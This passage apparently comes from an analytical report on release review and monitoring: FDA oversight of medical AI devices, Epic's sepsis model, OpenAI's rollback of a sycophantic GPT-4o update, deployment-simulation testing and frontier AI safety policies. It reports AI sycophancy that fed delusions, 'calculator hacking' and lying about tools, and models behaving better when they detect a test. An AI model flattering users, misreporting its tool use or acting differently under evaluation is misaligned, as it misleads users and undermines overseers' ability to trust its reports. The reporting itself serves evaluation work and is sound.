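A trial of patient outcomes would still be excessive for many of these devices. A cardiologist can check software's measurement of a heart chamber's volume, for example. The case for a trial is stronger when the benefit depends on how staff respond, as with software that decides whose scan a doctor reads first.

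### Approving changes in advance

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to answer questions. Preparing the submission takes additional time. This delay is small for a device that stays the same for ten years. But a maker that retrains its software twice a year and needs a 90-day review each time would have an improved version waiting for about half of every year.

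The delay can affect patients. If hospitals run the bleed software on 10,000 patients with bleeds a year, and a new version finds two more bleeds in every hundred, the old version will miss about 50 bleeds during a 13-week review that the new one would have flagged.

In 2022 Congress allowed device makers to submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. Once the FDA has authorised the device with the plan, the maker may carry out the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA finished its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, and reissued it in August 2025. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software* lists the three parts of a plan: the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and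 an assessment of their impact.

For the bleed software, the plan might allow the maker to retrain the same network up to twice a year on new CT scans of adults. Each new version would have to find at least 371 of the 400 bleeds in a test set from hospitals that supplied no training data, and raise no more false alarms than the version in use. The impact assessment might list the risk that training on scans from a new scanner could make the software less accurate on scans from old ones, so the plan would require separate results for each type of scanner. If a new version failed, the maker would keep using the current one.

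In March, the maker retrains the software on 20,000 scans from a new scanner. The new version finds 380 of the 400 bleeds and passes the other tests, so the maker updates the labelling and releases it. In September, the engineers add scans of strokes caused by blood clots, and the next version finds both clots and bleeds. Even if this version is better than anything on the market, the maker has to go back to the FDA before releasing it, because it has a new intended use and the plan contains no test for that use.

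*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding such cases. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for planned changes.

A plan of this kind is still a release gate, but the FDA reviews the test instead of each new version. Because the maker runs the test itself, it may be tempted to keep trying new versions until one passes. In the example, a version that really finds only 90% of bleeds would reach the pass mark of 371 about 4% of the time. If the maker tried ten such versions and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be nearly one in three. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans for each one.

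### Recalls after clearance

Recalls are the best available evidence of problems that clearance misses. A recall can mean a software correction, so the device doesn't always leave the hospital. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3% of the 950). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

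Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The researchers counted every pairing of a recall number with a device, so a few devices with many pairings heavily influence this figure. But recall risk still falls over time when each device is counted only once. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years (roughly 1.6% a year), and another 1.7% in the two years after that (less than 1% a year).

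This pattern suggests that many faults become apparent soon after hospitals start using a device, which is a reason to monitor new devices most closely in their first year. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data, similar to the expiring approval that could have stopped JPMorgan's risk model.

The study also found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. At that ratio, if 4% of devices with reported validation had a recall, about 10% of those without it would.

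Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap among 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Devices with a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware and has no reported problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, though both estimates had wide ranges. Hardware may explain part of the raw gap, since devices that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

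However, the adjustment may have gone too far. It also held constant the problems that people had already reported with each device, and poor testing may lead to recalls through those problems. Devices without clinical studies are probably riskier, but the size of the difference is uncertain, and neither study shows that requiring a clinical study would remove it.

Lee and colleagues also recommend prospective testing, but their results offer little support for it. Among devices with a recall, those validated on past data averaged 1.9 recalls, those validated prospectively averaged 2.0, and those with no validation averaged 3.4. This is a crude measure, but it suggests that even a test on stored records might be worth requiring.

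Recalls don't always fix the problem quickly. At the end of the study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that were more than three years old. A developer can roll back a web app in minutes, but a medical device may be running on hundreds of hospitals' own systems, and each hospital has to install the correction.

### Faults that nobody reports

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault. If so, some devices may have no recalls only because they have few users.

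The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report to it, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and nurses. Ren and colleagues searched for all 903 devices in MAUDE and in safety notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found no matching report for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched reports by the names of makers and devices, so they may have missed some.

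Of the 77 devices with a matching report in either source, 21 (27%) had a recall, compared with 2.7% of the rest. A regulator therefore has good reason to investigate devices that attract reports, but it can't treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety.

AI errors are also harder to notice than broken equipment. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but if software fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist misses it too, nobody knows there is anything to report. In a survey by ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, 31% of 124 respondents had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and another 35% weren't sure whether they had. Nine percent said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Most respondents worked in quality, safety, risk or compliance, so they should be better than most at spotting such errors. They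 most often encountered tools that draft notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient, so the survey covers more than the devices the FDA reviews.

### Epic's sepsis model

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software from the FDA's device rules, including software that gives recommendations to health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for those recommendations.

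Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it, although it had not gone through FDA clearance. Federal law excludes some software from device regulation if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. It is debatable whether Epic's model qualified, because the formula was proprietary and doctors could not easily check a high score.

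*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with a 4% increase in mortality.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

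Epic and the University of Michigan researchers were measuring different things. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. Those codes, which hospitals write for insurers, are a poor guide to when a patient became ill.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little information.

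FDA clearance might not have caught this, because Epic could have submitted the same favourable tests, and a 510(k) does not require an outside study. But a reviewer would at least have had a chance to ask how Epic defined sepsis and why it included antibiotics. Hospitals could also have read a public summary of the evidence before they switched the model on.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a clinical definition of sepsis and can be tuned to each hospital's records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, all of which had tuned it first. The new version sent alerts to staff while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

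| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking test, range across the four systems | 65–84% | 82–92% |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better everywhere, but at least 74% of the patients it flagged still didn't have sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its nurses with alerts.

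Even the 60% is generous. The study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the new version's scores are unreliable at that stage. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remainder caught about 42% of the total. (Doctors may need less help with patients who are already that ill when they arrive.)

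It is more worrying that over 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, according to Epic's own figures. That was four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after the replacement came out. Part of the reason may be that the new version takes work to tune. But the FDA had not cleared the model, so it had no clearance to revoke. Each hospital had to decide for itself whether to read the outside research showing that the model worked badly and act on it.

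Running the first version silently would also have been a good test. A hospital could have let it score patients for three months without showing anyone the scores, then counted how many cases it caught. This gives reviewers data from real use without exposing patients to bad advice, so it partly avoids the choice between lab testing and learning from deployment. A silent test can't show how doctors and nurses would respond to the alerts, so the hospital would still have to monitor that after launch.

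### The FDA's steps towards monitoring

In October 2025 the radiology company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to replace part of its premarket clearance with monitoring, by exempting several types of software for detecting, diagnosing and prioritising findings on scans. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that, under the proposal, a company that already held a clearance for such software could meet requirements for study after release instead of submitting a new 510(k).

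The FDA denied the 510(k) exemption request for radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, the agency cited differences in how well devices perform, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. It also rejected the idea that clearance of one product is grounds for trusting a company's next one. In its letter, quoted by Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency wrote that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind the device. The agency pointed companies to change control plans instead.

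The Radiological Society of North America had objected that the exemption would cover small improvements and also entirely new products, which could have new architectures or data sources. This seems the best argument against the petition. A change control plan already helps companies that want to improve existing products. And a reporting system that had no match for about half of the recalled devices is not ready to replace review of new ones.

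The FDA has been slower to improve monitoring. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including after sale. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed it as a priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) notes that the questions covered how to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time. Congress then told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after deployment.

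The most concrete step is an FDA contract, announced on 3 December 2026, for ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals (ECRI, 2026). *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data from devices in use, and publish the results on public dashboards. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the first hospitals will probably study only some of them. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better than average at running AI, which would make the devices look safer than they are elsewhere.

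ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, told a conference in November that hospitals should decide, before introducing an AI tool, who can take it out of use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) distinguishes three decisions hospitals need to assign: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and judging when it is safe to use again. A radiologist can make the first decision alone, but the other two affect colleagues and patients elsewhere in the hospital.

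Generative AI will make both clearance and monitoring harder. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses it, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August the agency published a discussion paper on how it might authorise such devices. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a proposal to base requirements on the medical stakes and how independently the device acts. Before release, the device would undergo a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. After release, the maker might have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as its own product.

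The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and it had drawn more than 500 comments by November, so firm rules are probably some way off.

Tools outside the device rules may get even less scrutiny. ECRI's *AI Resources* describes a proposed federal rule that would remove more than half of the certification criteria for health record software, including requirements on clinical decision support. ECRI's new contract covers medical devices, so a hospital that uses a sepsis model that the FDA hasn't cleared may still have to check for itself whether the model works.

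## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to release a new version of ChatGPT, and it reviewed each update itself. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), OpenAI's second explanation, is more candid and admits that some expert testers had doubts before the launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details from more than 40 current and former employees in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

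### From training to rollback

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

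Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the honest answer as long as approval has less than a third of the total weight. If approval starts at 10% and two changes each add 15 percentage points, either change alone leaves the honest answer ahead (25%), but both together put the flattering answer ahead (40%).

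The engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get a new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and thought it felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

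OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B test results and began the rollout on Thursday 24 April. Users complained as soon as they had the update. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". There were also reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas (VentureBeat, 2025).

By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted what was supposedly the old prompt, which included the line "Try to match the user's vibe". On Monday OpenAI started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier version back first, and paying users followed on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

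### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. The OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users seeking help with something harmful. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly to track progress.

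The A/B test could not reveal the model's sycophancy because it measured user approval, which OpenAI had just trained the model to increase. A larger trial using the same measure would have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. A staged release helps only if developers measure the problems they are trying to catch.

The expert testers noticed something wrong, but the sources disagree about how much. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI launched the update after its own reviewers had identified the problem. Either way, the reviewers lacked the authority to delay the launch.

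A company that stopped every launch over a tester's vague feeling would release very little, but it can turn the feeling into a quick test. OpenAI could have taken 500 ordinary conversations, generated answers with the old and new versions, and asked people whether the praise in each answer was deserved, without telling them which version wrote it. That might have taken a few days. The old version still worked and OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so the delay would have done little harm.

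### What the rollback saved and what it could not undo

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so withdrawing the update within five days of the first rollout spared many people its effects. OpenAI could do this because the model runs on servers it controls, unlike much medical AI. A developer that lets people download its model can't recall the copies.

But a rollback fixes a problem only if the restored version doesn't share it. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt, but acknowledges in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that this has less effect than retraining. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety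 tests, published at release.) OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had no good way to tell how far back to go.

The rollback also did nothing about conversations that had already taken place. OpenAI said the update could fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. If someone had quit a job on Saturday after an enthusiastic answer from ChatGPT, getting a better model on Tuesday would not have helped them. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no ready way to find the people who might need help.

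The extent of the lasting harm from those few days is unknown. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. That count is not limited to harm from the update. One of the best-known cases, a Californian teenager who died in April, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the update was released. The cases are better evidence of a problem across several versions, which returning to the previous version could not solve.

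The number of vulnerable users was probably large. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The same share in April 2025 would have been about 350,000 of the 500 million users. A few days of uncritical agreement could be most dangerous for these people, whether or not ChatGPT caused the signs.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its second account, OpenAI promised to:

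- add sycophancy tests to its release process
- approve each model's behaviour explicitly, and block launches over behaviour problems even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- offer volunteers an early "alpha" trial in some cases
- improve its offline tests (run on fixed sets of conversations) and its A/B tests
- check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
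- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations

OpenAI introduced the sycophancy tests with GPT-5 in August 2025. On the offline test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The live result is reassuring because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to do well on one score without improving as much elsewhere.

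OpenAI later added tests for related problems. For an update in October 2025, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). By September 2026, the company was testing models in long conversations with simulated users who show signs of distress or dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says these tests count violations in any of the model's answers, while the standard tests check only the last one. Checking every answer matters because OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

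OpenAI has also kept its promise on small updates at least some of the time. In August 2026, it published safety results, including mental health tests, for an incremental update to the model in ChatGPT.

The promise to block launches is the hardest to check. Before OpenAI's staff could use GPT-6 Astra widely, the model had to pass new alignment tests for unwanted behaviour. These tests are a real release gate for behaviour, but they rely on measurements rather than a tester's judgement. Poor results on other tests don't always stop a launch. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored lower than its predecessor on difficult prompts about gore (0.703, down from 0.867) and sexual content (0.806, down from 0.857). Both drops were statistically significant. OpenAI may have judged the new levels acceptable because these prompts are much harder than ordinary use.

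System cards can't settle the matter, because a model that testers kept from release would not usually get one. OpenAI could publish how many candidates it held back each year and whether a test or a person identified the problem in each case. Until it does, there is some reason for doubt, because the commercial pressure that favoured HH remains. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by year-end.

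### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a model before release on the things people ask it, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next answer. Another model grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the share of bad answers to forecast how often the model will misbehave in real use. After release, they check the forecast by running the same graders on real conversations.

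They tried this on several GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations. The usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. There were 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven, little better than chance. Three of the six failures with the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test could not show any change.

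Predicting the actual rate is harder. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but some were much worse. These are results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
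| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real ChatGPT, which engineers may be able to fix.

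A more basic problem is that, on average, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. They beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but for only three of the nine whose rates stayed about the same. The method is still useful because reviewers most need to know about large changes. But nobody knows before release which behaviours will change, so a reviewer who sees an alarming forecast can't be sure whether the model is worse or the simulation is wrong.

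The evidence that simulation beats difficult prompts at estimating rates is also weaker than it first appears. The simulation forecasts that the researchers registered before GPT-5.4's release were not significantly better (p = 0.13). After the release, they improved the method and made new forecasts without looking at the results. These did better, but the advantage was only just significant (p = 0.047) once the researchers corrected an error that had disadvantaged the difficult prompts.

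### Would it have caught the GPT-4o update?

Sycophancy isn't one of the 20 behaviours, so the forecasts would not have covered it. The two closest are encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional beliefs, and the simulation underestimated both for GPT-5.4. A reviewer would have seen a forecast of 10.6 for emotional reliance, compared with 12.6 for the previous model, and concluded that the rate was falling slightly. The actual rate was about two and a half times the previous model's.

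The method also includes an open-ended search for new kinds of misbehaviour, which would have had a better chance of catching HH's flattery. In a retrospective test, this search found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. HH's flattery was presumably far more common, so a few thousand replayed conversations should have contained many examples. But whoever runs the search must also treat excessive praise as a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI launched HH even though its testers had already seen the model's answers.

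Models also have more trouble recognising a test built from replayed conversations than an artificial one. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will be too favourable. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found serious misbehaviour in 34, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. The improvement was about as large without those tasks, though this can't rule out that a model suspected a test without writing it down.

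Outside reviewers can also use the method, but less accurately. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were typically within a factor of about three of the real rates, but errors were far larger for behaviour involving tools and longer tasks. An independent reviewer could check a chatbot this way, but would need newer data to check an agent.

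OpenAI's simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times daily. Developers need targeted tests for rare dangers, including the severe risks for which OpenAI sets separate thresholds.

Forecasts can also make review after release more effective. OpenAI began publishing them in its system cards in March 2026, with GPT-5.4. A company could agree before launch to investigate any behaviour that is more than twice as common as forecast. For emotional reliance, a sample of 100,000 real answers would have contained about 32 cases instead of the expected 11, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. At ChatGPT's scale, OpenAI could collect such a sample on the first day.

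## How frontier AI developers decide on release

OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o within about a day, but a rollback would not help if someone had already learned from a model how to make a biological weapon. The leading developers therefore have separate written policies for dangers this severe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* follow roughly the same plan. The company lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for them, and describes the protections it will put in place if a model has those capabilities.

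| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Dangers that trigger review | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; AI that evades control |
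| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance councils |
| Who else has a say | The board and a trust, mostly after the decision | A board committee, which can reverse the decision | Outside experts, if the company consults them |

Each company writes its own policy, judges whether it has complied, and can change the text. Governments have begun to set rules in this area, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

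### Anthropic's policy without the promise to pause

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second covers help with new kinds of weapon that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The third covers AI that a company relies on so heavily that the AI could do lasting damage through sabotage, for instance by tampering with the training of its successors. The fourth covers AI that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically accelerate progress.

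In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next threshold, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

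Anthropic's reason is that the public faces the combined risk from every developer. If five companies each contribute a fifth of the risk, a pause by one removes at most 20%, and less if its customers move to a careless competitor. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and notes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critical reply, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether the company broke promises others had relied on.

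The argument about combined risk is sound within limits, but every developer can make it, and if they all do, none will pause. A promise to stop also matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic has given up a rule that would have bound it in that situation.

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the research threshold, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case for safety or loses the lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if several companies are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. This may well be the normal case, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".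 The policy does say that Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

Anthropic's procedure resembles concurrent review more than a gate. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of one for each release. Staff draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how development and deployment should proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, are told of the decision afterwards. Their approval is necessary only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models are just as dangerous.

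When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of the new model too. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives a quarterly summary of reported breaches. These channels help expose a bad decision, but none of them lets an employee stop a launch.

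### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI divides dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development too. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

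When OpenAI develops a model that can, for example, find and exploit weaknesses in well-defended computer systems, the staff who tested it report on its capabilities and others report on the safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviews both reports and can recommend release, further tests or stronger protections. Leadership then decides, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can overturn that decision.

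OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the same month, notes that the framework does not say how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. A launch team could accept 70% confidence while a reviewer required 99%, and both would be consistent with the framework. The critique does welcome the framework's attention to models that misbehave while OpenAI's own staff are using them.

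OpenAI has also narrowed its framework. It no longer treats mass manipulation as one of its critical risks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list, so the same model could face a formal review for manipulation at Google DeepMind but only ordinary usage rules at OpenAI.

The clause that drew most attention lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) connected it to the growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's own conditions require it to confirm that real-world risks have changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. The announcement is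 the best of these conditions because outsiders could see that the company had invoked the clause. The others depend on OpenAI's own judgment at a time when it is losing customers.

In August 2026, after a few days of testing its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities, the top level on its scale. It announced this the next morning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI has since released Astra, so the finding did not permanently prevent its release.

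Google DeepMind tests for what it calls critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold below each level, which should prompt a response before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches a critical level, the company must write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), and an internal governance body must approve it before public release. For models that could speed up AI research, the September 2025 version of its safety framework extends this review to large-scale internal deployment. Google DeepMind also says its adoption of the protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

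All three companies have therefore given themselves an exception that depends on what competitors do. Each clause is reasonable by itself, but together they let the least careful developer influence how strict the others are.

### What Europe asks for at release

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds a reader from outside the company. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

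For the most capable models, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report describing the model, the tests and their results, the protections, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company should send the report to the European AI Office by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. A company acting in good faith can submit an interim version at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later, so users may have the model for three weeks before regulators receive the full report.

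Companies do not need the AI Office's approval before launch, so the reporting duty is a much weaker check than the FDA's clearance of medical devices. But since August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information, impose fines, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that has to explain in writing why a risk is acceptable, to a regulator that can later fine it, has some reason to run the tests before release. Unlike the companies' own policies, the reporting duty does not lapse because a competitor has behaved badly.

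### Limited access to Claude Mythos

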